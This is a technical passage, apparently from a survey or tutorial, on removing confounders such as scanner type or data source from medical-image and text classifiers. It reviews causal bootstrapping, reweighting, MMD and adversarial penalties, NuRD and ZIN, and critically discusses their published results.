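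Their last experiment predicted the party of Canadian members of parliament from speeches, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. In the training parliament the Liberals governed, so the cells for opposition Liberals and governing Conservatives were empty. In the later parliament, used for testing, the Conservatives governed. After they added five examples from the later parliament to the training data, downsampling was five to fifteen points ahead of the other methods. With 58 added, back-door adjustment was ahead. Even a few examples from an empty cell can therefore be valuable.

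### Causal bootstrapping

Little and Badawy (2020), in *Causal bootstrapping*, derive resampling schemes from the causal graph. Their target is p(x | do(y)), the distribution of images that would result if someone could set each patient's disease status by experiment and leave everything else alone. With a recorded confounder,

$$p(x\mid do(y))=\sum_c P(x\mid y,c)\,P(c).$$

To create a training example with label y, the back-door form of causal bootstrapping draws from the patients with that label, choosing each with probability proportional to 1/P(y | c). If the developer draws nP(y) examples for each label, a patient appears P(y)/P(y | c) times on average, which is the weight derived above. The method is therefore a randomised version of reweighting, and the resulting dataset can be used with any learning algorithm without modifying the algorithm.

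For the result to have a causal meaning, the disease Y must not affect C, and C must block every indirect path in the graph between Y and the image that has an arrow pointing into Y. The scanner meets the first condition only partly, because pneumonia can affect which machine a patient gets. Resampling still imitates a hospital where scanner and disease are unrelated, but it leaves out the part of the disease's effect on the image that runs through the choice of scanner.

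Little and Badawy tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits whose brightness depended on the digit. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 96% on test pictures with the same association and 58% on pictures without it. After resampling, the scores were 97% and 93%. They also pooled voice recordings from three studies of Parkinson's disease that differed in country, language and proportion of patients. Resampling raised accuracy from 57% to 69% on test recordings without the association between study and disease, but lowered it from 90% to 73% on recordings with it. The resampled classifier is more useful for a new clinic, although 69% accuracy is modest.

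The method also works with deep networks. In *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and from Stanford to predict atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They sampled the images so that the hospital matched the label 95% of the time in training, and reversed the association in one test set. They also tested on images from a third source, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table gives the AUROC.

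| Training method | Hospital and label unrelated | Association reversed | NIH images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the images | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary training with hospital as an extra input | 0.59 | 0.08 | Not applicable |
| Causal bootstrapping | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Upsampling | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The ordinary network did far worse than chance when the association was reversed. Giving a network the confounder as an input did not help, because the network could then use the shortcut directly and no step averaged out the confounder. Upsampling and causal bootstrapping performed about equally well, which is expected because both correct for the same recorded variable. Gowda and colleagues also found that ordinarily trained networks relied more on the hospital when the true signs of the label were harder to learn, so subtle diseases may need the correction most.

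Resampling creates copies of images, and the test is too easy if copies of the same image appear in both the training and test sets. Little and Badawy warn that flexible models can memorise individual observations. The developer should keep all copies of an image, and preferably all images of a patient, in the same set.

### Using a mediator when nobody recorded the confounder

The front-door form of causal bootstrapping does not need C. It needs a recorded mediator Z between the label and the image, so that Y → Z → X. An unrecorded confounder U may influence both Y and X. Three conditions must hold: the whole effect of Y on X passes through Z, nothing unrecorded influences both Y and Z, and Y blocks every indirect path between Z and X. To create an example with label y, the algorithm draws from *all* patients, giving patient i the weight

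$$w_i=\frac{P(z_i\mid y)}{n\,P(z_i\mid y_i)},$$

and attaches the label y to that patient's image, whatever the original label was.

Suppose Z records whether fluid has filled part of the lung, which happens in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of others. When the algorithm creates examples of pneumonia, it gives patients who have pneumonia a relative weight of 1. A patient without pneumonia gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 if fluid is present and 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, if it is not. The algorithm can label these patients' images as pneumonia because, under the conditions above, the disease affects the image only by producing fluid. Since the algorithm draws on the whole population for both labels, U has the same distribution in both new groups, and the confounding disappears.

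These conditions are hard to meet. In the running example, pneumonia affects the image through the choice of scanner as well as through the fluid, which breaks one condition. If older patients are both more prone to pneumonia and more likely to develop fluid once they have it, age influences both Y and Z, which breaks another. Z must also vary among patients with the same label. If Z determined Y completely, the weights would be 1 for patients who already have the chosen label and 0 for the rest, so resampling would reproduce the original data.

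*Mechanism Learning* (Mao and Little, 2024) trains ordinary classifiers on data from front-door resampling. When background brightness confounded the digits in training, this gave 92% accuracy on digits without the confounding, compared with 74% for ordinary training. The algorithm was not given the brightness, but Mao and Little had built the data to satisfy the front-door conditions. Gowda and colleagues report a similar success on their chest X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.74 when the association was reversed, but they had generated the mediator artificially.

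Mao and Little also used real brain images from 82 CT scans, with the type of bleeding as the label. The mediator was the region of bleeding that two radiologists had marked, which a neural network compressed to ten numbers. The table shows average accuracy over 30 repetitions.

| Training method | Original test data | Resampled test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Mechanism learning | 0.87 | 0.84 |

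This is weaker evidence than it looks. Mao and Little had no scans known to be free of confounding, so they made the second test set with the same resampling procedure that produced the training data for mechanism learning. If the conditions fail, or the estimate of P(z | y) is poor, the procedure attaches wrong labels to images in both sets, and a network that learned from them has an advantage on that test set. The mediator is also very close to the label, since a scan without bleeding has no region to mark. Scans from another hospital would be a better test.

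### The DeconDTN benchmark

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (May 2026) compares many methods on text with a recorded binary confounder. Its three main datasets concern drug abuse in 4,405 clinical notes, mortality in 16,282 hospital records and hate speech in 51,847 online texts. In each, C is the source of the text. The two labels are equally common, as are the two sources, but the rate of positive labels is four times as high in one source as in the other. These are the same proportions as in the table with cells of 400, 100, 100 and 400. The main test set reverses the association between source and label and keeps everything else fixed.

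For each method, the researchers tried 16 random settings, chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the reversed test sets for some of the methods.

| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
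| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| MMD, which penalises differences between sources | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Most of the remaining methods also average between 0.56 and 0.60. The exception is LISA, which trains on blends of two examples that have the same label but different sources, or the same source but different labels. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* mentions a suggestion that such blending works mainly because it balances the training data. If so, all three of the best methods get their results by balancing the data.

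The 0.01 gap between upsampling and downsampling means little, since results for single datasets varied by 0.02 to 0.05 between seeds. Balancing does not solve the problem. On the mortality data, the worst group's accuracy rose by ten points but was still below 50%.

The invariance methods performed poorly partly because they do not suit the task. When 20% of texts from one source are positive and 80% from the other, even a genuine sign of drug abuse violates IRM's constraint, just as the lung signs would across hospitals with different prevalence. Group DRO minimises the larger of the two sources' losses, but the classifier does poorly on particular combinations of source and label. The mismatch is only part of the explanation, because an adversarial method that compares the sources separately for each label averaged only 0.56.

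The benchmark suits downsampling because, with equal margins and a moderate association, downsampling keeps 40% of the data. It would keep 2% in the case with cells of 495 and 5. The library includes back-door adjustment, but the published comparison has no result for it. An earlier paper, *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023), applied it to the drug-abuse notes, which come from the University of Washington and from MIMIC, a public database of hospital records.

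When data are pooled from two institutions, a network can identify the source from many clues, because the institutions differ in vocabulary, templates and patients all at once, whereas two scanners in one hospital may differ only in contrast and text markings. A developer who pools sources can also go back to either one for more positive or negative cases, while a single hospital's policy on scanners may leave one combination of Y and C nearly empty for years. The weights are calculated the same way in both settings, because they depend only on the counts of Y and C. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* also reports that upsampling and downsampling consistently helped when the confounder was patients' sex, the race mentioned in online comments or the genre of a text. The experiment on sex is closest to the single-site problem.

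### Rare categories, several confounders and continuous values

A hospital may have 20 scanners, some of which it rarely uses. Suppose one of them took ten images, and one of the ten patients had pneumonia. Downsampling to equal cells would keep one patient for each combination of scanner and label, or 40 in all. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes the general problem that the rarest category limits the usable sample. Weighting works better here. If 30% of all patients have pneumonia, that patient gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, which does little harm. If none of the ten had pneumonia, the developer would have to leave out that scanner's images or merge them with those of a scanner assumed to produce similar images.

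With several confounders, C stands for their combination, and balancing each one separately isn't enough. Pneumonia could be unrelated to scanner and unrelated to ward, yet still be common among patients from one ward on one scanner, and a network can learn that combination.

The developer can avoid the counting by fitting a model that predicts the label from the confounders alone and using its probabilities as the denominator in P(y)/P(y | c). This works with many variables, but the weights become extreme when the confounders together predict the label well. If 30% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with pneumonia whose predicted probability of it was 1% would get a weight of 0.3/0.01 = 30. Capping the weights at, say, 10 makes the result more stable but leaves some of the association between the confounders and the label.

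The same model can handle a continuous confounder, such as a scanner's exposure setting. Little and Badawy estimate P(y | c) from patients with similar values of C, using kernel density estimates, which replace each observation with a small smooth bump. They warn that these estimates become unreliable when data are scarce or C has many dimensions, and suggest that a simpler parametric model may then do better. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* treats continuous confounders as an open problem, partly because several of the methods it compares have no natural version for them. Dividing the exposure setting into "high" and "low" makes every method usable, but any association between exposure and the label within each band remains, and narrower bands again leave some cells with few patients.

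## Penalising dependence on a recorded confounder

Reweighting makes the scanner useless as evidence about pneumonia, but it leaves every trace of the scanner in the images, and a network trained on limited data may still use some of them. A developer who recorded which scanner took each image can also add a term to the loss that penalises differences in the network's internal features between portable and fixed images.

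### The objective of Makar and colleagues

Makar and colleagues want a classifier for the family of hospitals that differ only in P(C | Y). They assume an anti-causal task with a binary C. They also assume that the disease affects the image only through V, the signs in the lungs, and that V can be determined completely from the image.

One hospital in that family, with distribution P°, has no association between disease and scanner. Under P°, the rest of the image adds no information about Y once V is known, so the best classifier uses V alone. P(V | Y) and P(Y) are the same throughout the family, so this classifier has the same risk at every hospital in it.

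To find that classifier, Makar and colleagues split the network into a representation φ, which turns the image into features, and a final classifier h. They minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)+\alpha\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_w(\phi_0,\phi_1).$$

The weights $w_i$ are the same as in plain reweighting and turn averages over the training data into averages under P°. The features of fixed and portable images are φ₀ and φ₁, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

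MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. It takes a class Ω of functions, finds the one whose average differs most between two distributions, and returns that difference:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\omega\in\Omega}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\omega(Z)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\omega(Z)]\big).$$

Makar and colleagues choose a class Ω rich enough that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. They can compute its square without searching through Ω. A kernel k(φᵢ, φⱼ) measures the similarity of two images' features, from 1 for identical features down towards 0. The squared MMD is the weighted average similarity among fixed images, plus the weighted average among portable images, minus twice the weighted average between the two groups.

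A network can overfit the penalty by matching the two groups on the training images but not on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore use validation folds to choose α and the kernel's width. They compute the weighted MMD on each fold, discard any model whose average MMD differs significantly from zero (p < 0.05 in a t-test), and pick the remaining model that predicts best. With five folds the t-test has little power, so a model can pass it and still depend somewhat on the scanner.

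### Why the penalty needs the weights

Without weights, the lung rule flags 57% of portable images but 30% of fixed ones, so the penalty would push the network away from it, even though it is the right rule. After weighting, 30% of patients on each scanner are sick, so the rule flags 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 40% of images from each scanner and is not penalised. Makar and colleagues prove that, for linear models trained without weights, any penalty strict enough to force the discrepancy close to zero excludes the best classifier.

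Weights without a penalty would be enough with unlimited data, under the assumptions above. With limited data, a few heavily weighted patients make the result noisy. The penalty reduces the noise by ruling out models that depend on the scanner. Suppose the model is linear, and let Δ be the difference between the average fixed image and the average portable image under P°. If the MMD is at most τ, the model's coefficients along Δ have a size of at most τ/‖Δ‖. A standard upper bound on overfitting then falls from the first expression to the second:

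$$\frac{A\sqrt{B_V^2+B_C^2}}{\sqrt n}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{A\,B_V+\tau B_C/\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt n}.$$

A limits the overall size of the coefficients, $B_C$ is how far images extend along Δ, and $B_V$ is how far they extend in all other directions. If $B_C$ is three times $B_V$ and τ is zero, the bound shrinks by a factor of √10, as much as it would with ten times the data. The real improvement may be smaller, since both expressions are upper bounds.

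### A bound on the risk at other hospitals

If the MMD between φ₀ and φ₁ under P° is at most τ, Makar and colleagues prove that the risk at any hospital T in the family satisfies

$$R_T(f)<R_{P^\circ}(f)+2\tau.$$

Let r(y, c) be the average loss among patients with label y and scanner c. Moving from P° to T only changes how the patients with each label are divided between the scanners, so

$$R_T(f)-R_{P^\circ}(f)=\sum_y\beta_y\,P(y)\,[r(y,0)-r(y,1)],$$

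where β_y is the change in the share of patients with label y who get scanner 0. It lies between −1 and 1. A small MMD keeps the size of P(y)[r(y, 0) − r(y, 1)] to at most τ for each of the two labels, which gives 2τ.

The proof assumes that Ω contains the loss and the product of the loss and the label, and that the representation determines the label exactly. The second assumption is demanding, since even the best classifier based on the lung signs misdiagnoses 25% of patients in the running example.

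Without that condition, the bound can fail. For example, a rule might flag 90% of sick patients and 10% of well ones on the fixed scanner, but a random 34% of patients on the portable one. Under P° it flags 34% of images from each scanner, so the MMD between its outputs on the two scanners is zero. It misclassifies 23% of patients under P° and 44% at a hospital that has only portable scanners. A penalty that compared the scanners separately among sick and well patients would penalise this rule.

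### Birds and chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues first tested the method on photographs of gulls and warblers pasted onto water or land backgrounds. In training, the background matched the type of bird 90% of the time. Over 20 simulations, combining the weights with the MMD penalty gave the highest AUROC, especially when the association between bird and background in the test data was far from that in training. Using the weights alone worked best among the methods without an MMD penalty. The penalty without weights gave steady but poor results, as the theory predicts.

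The penalty also helped when the training backgrounds were unrelated to the birds, which fits the argument about noise. However, those backgrounds were made from a few hundred hand-picked clear pictures. With the full set, which included many ambiguous backgrounds, no method was clearly best when backgrounds and birds were unrelated.

The medical test used chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset from Stanford, to distinguish pneumonia from no findings, with patients' sex as C. The researchers removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the women had pneumonia, compared with 10% of the men. The weights then range from 0.33 to 7, and the effective sample size is 43% of the actual sample size. The table shows the average AUROC over five simulations.

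| Training method | Sex and pneumonia unrelated | Same association as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Penalty only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Separate penalty for each label, no weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Adding the penalty to the weights raised the AUROC by 0.06 on the shifted data and barely lowered it on the original distribution. The 0.71 for ordinary training is suspiciously low, because ordinary training should do well when the association stays the same. Its standard error was 0.06, so some of those runs may have trained badly. The comparison between weights alone and weights plus penalty is more trustworthy, because its standard errors were 0.02 or less.

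The separate penalty for each label fits the causal graph without any weights, but it is hard to estimate because networks train on small batches of images. If 10% of patients are sick, a batch of 16 contains only one or two sick patients to compare across scanners. The combined method was far more accurate than the separate penalty at that batch size.

For a confounder with several categories, Makar and colleagues suggest one MMD term for each pair of categories, so 20 scanners would need 190 terms. They also mention a different measure of dependence that handles many categories at once.

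### Penalties on text classifiers

Veitch and colleagues penalise the classifier's output rather than its internal features, and use no weights. They fine-tuned the language model BERT with a penalty for either $f(X)\perp C$ or $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$. In one task, the model predicted whether readers had found an Amazon review helpful, with the review's sentiment as $C$. This task is causal, so $f(X)\perp C$ is the matching condition. As the association between sentiment and helpfulness reversed, the unpenalised model's accuracy fell below chance. Accuracy fell less for models with the matching penalty, although they were slightly less accurate on the original distribution.

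They also used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may contradict the first. Annotators who had to write a contradiction often used words such as "not", so negation is a shortcut. The task is anti-causal because the annotators wrote each sentence to fit a given label. The matching penalty, which encourages $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$, greatly raised worst-group accuracy with little loss overall, while the mismatched penalty did no better than ordinary training. When the matching penalty was too strong, worst-group accuracy fell to zero because the model gave every pair the same label, which satisfies the condition perfectly.

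### Features that mix the disease and the scanner

Makar and colleagues assume that the image reveals V completely, so their penalty only reduces noise. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* and show that weights can then fail even with unlimited data.

In a version of their example, Y is a number with variance 1, and the inputs are X₁ = Y − C + noise and X₂ = Y + C + noise. In the balanced population, C has variance 0.5 and is independent of Y, and the noise has variance 1.5 in X₁ and 0.5 in X₂. The best predictor in this population is proportional to 1.5X₁ + 2.5X₂, which gives X₂ more weight because it is less noisy. But this sum equals 4Y + C plus noise, so it still depends on the confounder. At a site where C is close to −5Y, the sum moves in the opposite direction to Y.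 The unweighted sum X₁ + X₂ equals 2Y plus noise, so it works at every site.

Their method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), looks for such combinations in two steps. The first creates data in which Y and C are independent, either by weighting or by generating new images from a model of P(X | Y, C). The second learns a representation r(X) and a predictor by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y\mid r(X))\big]-\lambda\,I\big([Y,r(X)];C\big)$$

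on the balanced data. The last term is the mutual information between C and the pair formed by the label and the representation, which is zero only if C is independent of the pair. An auxiliary network estimates it during training. Since Y and C are already independent in these data, a value of zero is equivalent to $r(X)\perp C\mid Y$, so the penalty would catch the rule that flags a random 34% of portable images.

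NuRD also works when C has too many values to count. Puli and colleagues used the border of each image as C because it shows the background or the scanner but not the bird or the lungs. They computed the weights with a model that predicts Y from the border. On bird photographs with the association reversed, NuRD reached 83% accuracy, compared with 66% for ERM and 90% for a model trained on unconfounded data.

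They then mixed chest X-rays from CheXpert and the MIMIC database so that 90% of pneumonia images came from MIMIC and 90% of healthy ones from CheXpert. With the association reversed, accuracy rose from 37% to 61%, though the version that generated images reached only 41%. The gain to 61% is large, but chance is 50% and the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels. A border also cannot capture every way a scanner affects how the lungs look.

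### Training against an adversary

Another way to measure dependence is to train a second network, the adversary, to predict C from the classifier's output. The classifier f and the adversary g then work against each other:

$$\min_f\max_g\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[-\log g(C\mid f(X))].$$

The adversary learns to lower its own loss, and the classifier learns to raise that loss while still predicting Y. Unlike in domain-adversarial training, which fails with one site, the adversary here predicts a recorded variable that varies within the hospital.

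In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) study a setting similar to the running example. Their confounder C is the direction of the X-ray beam, which runs from front to back on portable scanners and usually from back to front on fixed ones. They trained on CheXpert alone and tested on MIMIC.

| Training method | AUROC, CheXpert | AUROC, MIMIC |
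|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| View as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Discarding images to equalise pneumonia rates | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Resampling by weight | 0.685 | 0.648 |
| Adversary | 0.747 | 0.739 |

This evidence is useful because the second hospital is real. The adversary gained 0.036 there but lost 0.044 at the training hospital. The poor result for weighting is hard to explain. Pneumonia rates were 2.1% and 3.9% in the two views, so the weights lie between about 0.6 and 1.1 and should have had little effect. The AUROC also varied widely between repetitions, which suggests unstable training rather than a general weakness of weighting.

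Janizek and colleagues imposed $f(X)\perp C$, although the task is mainly anti-causal. This matters little here because over 96% of images in each view have no pneumonia label, so matching the distribution of scores across views overall nearly matches it among patients without that label. With a common disease, the adversary should train on patients with the same label. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* does this, so the features keep any association with $C$ that comes only from the disease.

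An adversary can also handle several confounders. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* (Leming, Das and Im, 2023) trained on 17,076 brain scans from Massachusetts General Hospital while removing demographic and technical confounders. The method improved detection of Alzheimer's disease, but it also excluded scans unlike the training data, so the adversary may not account for all of the improvement.

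### An exact solution for Gaussian data

Adversaries and mutual-information estimates make training less stable. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (Bounos, Groisman and colleagues, 2025) avoids both when X, Y and C are jointly Gaussian and the features are linear. Optimal transport moves one distribution onto another with as little change as possible. Here it changes the values of C just enough to make them independent of Y. For Gaussian data, the result is the residual from regressing C on Y, up to a constant. A linear feature W satisfies $W\perp C\mid Y$ exactly when it is uncorrelated with that residual.

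With one label and one confounder, the method standardises X and chooses a direction a of length one to maximise

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}(a^\top b)^2-\lambda(a^\top d)^2,$$

where b is the covariance of X with Y, and d is its covariance with the standardised residual. The solution is the leading eigenvector of a small explicit matrix, so training needs no iterative search for the network's weights. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary least squares, and values near 1 remove nearly all dependence on C given Y.

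Bounos and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. In one experiment, the error of least squares was about three times as large at the target as at the source. As λ approached 1, the source error rose and the target error fell until the two were equal. When the two sites shared part of the association between Y and C, the best λ was 0.84, because some of the confounder's information still helped. A developer with one site cannot find that value from the data. The method also beat least squares in another experiment, but those results are less informative because Bounos and colleagues chose λ by the target error, which a developer with one site cannot measure.

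### When the disease and the scanner share features

The main objection to all these penalties is that the same feature may carry information about both the disease and the confounder. Suppose pneumonia makes the lungs hazy and the portable scanner makes the whole image hazy. Haze then reveals the scanner even among patients with the same diagnosis, so a strong penalty discourages the use of haze, and the network may lose a real sign of disease. Janizek and colleagues found that pixels throughout the image, including the lungs, helped to identify the view, so cropping would not separate signs of disease from signs of the view.

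Comparing patients with the same label does not solve this, but the network may still be able to recover the information. If the text on the film identifies the scanner, the network can subtract the haze that the scanner adds, much as X₁ + X₂ cancels C. If nothing in the image separates the two sources of haze, the developer has to choose between accuracy and independence.

Accuracy on ordinary validation data can fall because the penalty has damaged the disease signal or because the classifier has given up a shortcut. Accuracy on balanced or weighted validation data is more informative, since the shortcut does not help there. If the penalised model is less accurate on these data than a model trained with weights alone, the penalty is probably removing signs of disease. An adversary that does no better than chance is not enough to show that the disease signal has survived, because it would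 also fail against a classifier that gave everyone the same score.

### When to add a penalty to rebalancing

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tested penalties with and without rebalancing (upsampling rare combinations of label and confounder). Most of the networks split the features into one half for the label and one for the confounder, and penalised dependence between the halves. The confounder matched the label in 95% of training images. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with sex as the confounder. The other was to detect drusen (deposits in the retina), with an artificial image filter as the confounder. The table gives the AUROC when the association between label and confounder is reversed.

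| Penalty | Lung fluid, penalty alone | Lung fluid, with rebalancing | Drusen, penalty alone | Drusen, with rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Adversary | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMD between the halves | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Distance correlation compares the distances between images in one half with those in the other, and is zero only if the halves are independent. Adding it to rebalancing helped on drusen but made no real difference on lung fluid, where results varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between folds. The adversary made the lung-fluid results worse. It also lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85 on balanced test data, which suggests that it removed some of the disease signal.

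The MMD results from Müller and Berens are not evidence against Makar and colleagues' method, which compares the distribution of the same features between two groups of patients. Müller and Berens instead compared the distribution of one half of the features with that of the other half. This does not measure dependence, because two identical halves would be completely dependent but have an MMD of zero.

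After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still predict sex from the label half of the features with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% after adding a distance correlation penalty. Yet the two models detected lung fluid about equally well. Traces of the confounder in the features do little harm if the final layer does not use them, so they are not enough reason to add a penalty.

A developer should therefore start with rebalancing and check whether the classifier's scores still differ between scanners among patients with the same label. If they do, a penalty is worth trying, particularly when the rare cells are small and the scanner is easy to recognise. A penalty is less promising when the scanner and label are only weakly associated. On a digit task, Müller and Berens saw no substantial gain from any method until the confounder matched the label in more than 85% of training images.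 Jones and Glocker also give reason for caution, having found that removal does harm when an attribute is hard to predict from the image. A penalty should supplement the rebalancing weights rather than replace them, because penalties without rebalancing did worse than simple resampling in the *DeconDTN-Toolkit* comparison.

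## Using proxies and metadata when the confounder was not recorded

Rebalancing and penalties both use the value of the confounder for every training patient. Paul and colleagues call out-of-distribution generalisation fundamentally infeasible when the confounders are unknown, but many hospitals have indirect information about them. A hospital may not know which scanner took an image but still have its date or the ward that ordered it. Metadata M, such as the date, may show when conditions changed inside the hospital, so a method can treat the periods as separate environments. A proxy S, such as a ward code, may contain enough information to reconstruct an unrecorded confounder U statistically.

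### Splitting one dataset by its metadata

Suppose the hospital changed its policy on portable scanners in July. The lung feature X1 matches the label 75% of the time all year, while the scanner feature X2 matches it 80% of the time before July and 90% afterwards. If the data are pooled over the year, no method can tell which feature is stable. A developer who has the dates can tell, provided they know to split the data in July.

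ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose in response to their own impossibility theorem, learns where to divide. A function ρ takes a patient's metadata and returns K shares that add up to 1, one for each inferred environment. Let $R$ be the average loss over all patients and $R_{\rho,k}$ the loss in which each patient counts in proportion to their share of environment k. With features Φ, a common classifier g and a separate classifier $g_k$ for each environment, ZIN solves

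$$\min_{g,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,g_1,\dots,g_K}\ R(g,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{\rho,k}(g,\Phi)-R_{\rho,k}(g_k,\Phi)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the improvement from giving environment k its own classifier. If the features have the same relation to the label in every environment, separate classifiers don't help. Training chooses the ρ that divides the data so that the improvement is largest, and then chooses Φ to exclude features whose relation to the label differs between the resulting environments.

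In the July example, the best division is the true one, and the log losses are as follows.

| Features used | Loss of the common classifier | Improvement from separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| X1 (lungs) | 0.562 | 0 |
| X2 (scanner) | 0.423 | 0.0100 |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.0085 |

ZIN adds λ times the last column to the middle one. When λ is small, using both features gives the lowest total, as in ERM. Using X1 alone gives the lowest total once λ exceeds about 24. λ has to be this large because the scanner's reliability changed by only ten percentage points.

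The full min-max problem is hard to train, so Lin and colleagues replace the bracketed improvement with the squared slope of the loss in each environment, much as IRMv1 does. They first train an ordinary model while adjusting ρ to find the division with the steepest slopes, then fix ρ and train the final model with the penalty. The final model takes only the image as input. The number of environments K had little effect in their experiments, and they normally used two.

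### The two conditions on the metadata

Write H(Y | A) for the lowest average log loss that any classifier can reach when it sees only A. Let V be the invariant features and $W_j$ any single spurious feature. ZIN needs metadata that satisfy

$$H(Y\mid V,\rho(M))=H(Y\mid V)\quad\text{for every }\rho,$$

$$H(Y\mid W_j)-H(Y\mid W_j,\rho(M))\ge c>0\quad\text{for some }\rho.$$

The first condition is that the metadata add no information about the label once the invariant features are known. The second is that each spurious feature's relation to the label changes across at least one split of the data that the metadata allow.

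Lin and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and with a suitable λ, ZIN selects exactly the invariant features. The proof also assumes that the model is flexible enough, that each feature adds some information about the label, and that combining a spurious feature with others does not eliminate its penalty. λ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the predictive value of the spurious features, but not too large, because it also multiplies any error in fitting the classifiers.

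The conditions are also necessary. If the first fails, some invariant features incur a penalty, and a large enough λ removes them. If the second fails for some spurious feature, that feature incurs no penalty and improves prediction, so ZIN keeps it. These results apply to choosing among listed features. Lin and colleagues extend the guarantee to linear mixtures of features, provided there are enough inferred environments and they differ sufficiently, but they give no guarantee for deep networks.

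A record breaks the first condition if it directly affects the label or if the label affects it. For example, the label affects order priority because doctors give sicker patients priority. In the extreme case, ρ can put all sick patients in one environment and all well patients in the other. A separate classifier for each environment is then perfect without using the image, so even the lung signs incur a penalty. The same happens if M identifies each patient uniquely, because ρ can memorise the labels. An exact timestamp is nearly unique to each patient, so the month is a safer choice.

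Even the month can cause problems in an anti-causal task. If pneumonia is more common in winter than in summer, infected-looking lungs are a stronger sign of it in winter, just as they are at a hospital with a higher prevalence. The month then adds information about the diagnosis beyond the lung signs, so ZIN penalises those signs. A developer could first reweight patients by P(y)/P(y | m), which makes pneumonia equally common in both seasons. The first condition then holds for the lung signs if the disease looks the same all year.

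Lin and colleagues tested the conditions on artificial data in which a spurious feature's reliability varied from north to south but not from east to west. Ordinary training scored 16.6% at the worst test site.

| Metadata given to ZIN | Condition broken | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 77.3% |
| North–south coordinate | None | 77.2% |
| East–west coordinate | Second | 16.8% |
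| The input X itself | First | 26.0% |
| X and Y | First | 58.9% |

Adding an irrelevant coordinate did no harm, which supports the advice to supply as much metadata as the first condition allows. A developer with only the east–west coordinate would have ended up with an ordinary classifier and seen no sign during training that anything was wrong.

### How well ZIN works

In another artificial dataset, the spurious feature's reliability changed halfway through the time period. ZIN received the time of each example but not the time of the change. The table compares its accuracy at the worst test site with that of IRM, which received the data already split at the change.

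| Spurious feature right (first half, second half) | Invariant feature right | ERM | ZIN | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, 70% | 90% | 57.3% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 99.9%, 90% | 90% | 23.4% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 99.9%, 90% | 80% | 7.6% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

ZIN performs almost as well as the method that is given the halves, even though it has to find them. Both methods do worse when the spurious feature varies less, so a hospital whose practices have barely changed has little to gain from either.

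The tests on real data are less clear-cut. Lin and colleagues selected celebrity photographs from CelebA so that most women smiled and most men did not, and the task was to recognise smiling. ZIN was not given gender, but it received up to seven other annotations, such as age, glasses and blond hair. With one annotation, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ERM's. This rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, while IRM reached 75.0% using gender itself. One of the seven annotations, high cheekbones, may well break the first condition because smiling raises the cheeks.

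To predict house prices, they trained on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and tested on later ones, using the year of construction as metadata. ZIN's worst squared error was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ERM and 0.68 for IRM with the training data divided by decade. The year of construction normally affects price directly, but they normalised prices within each year, which removes much of that effect.

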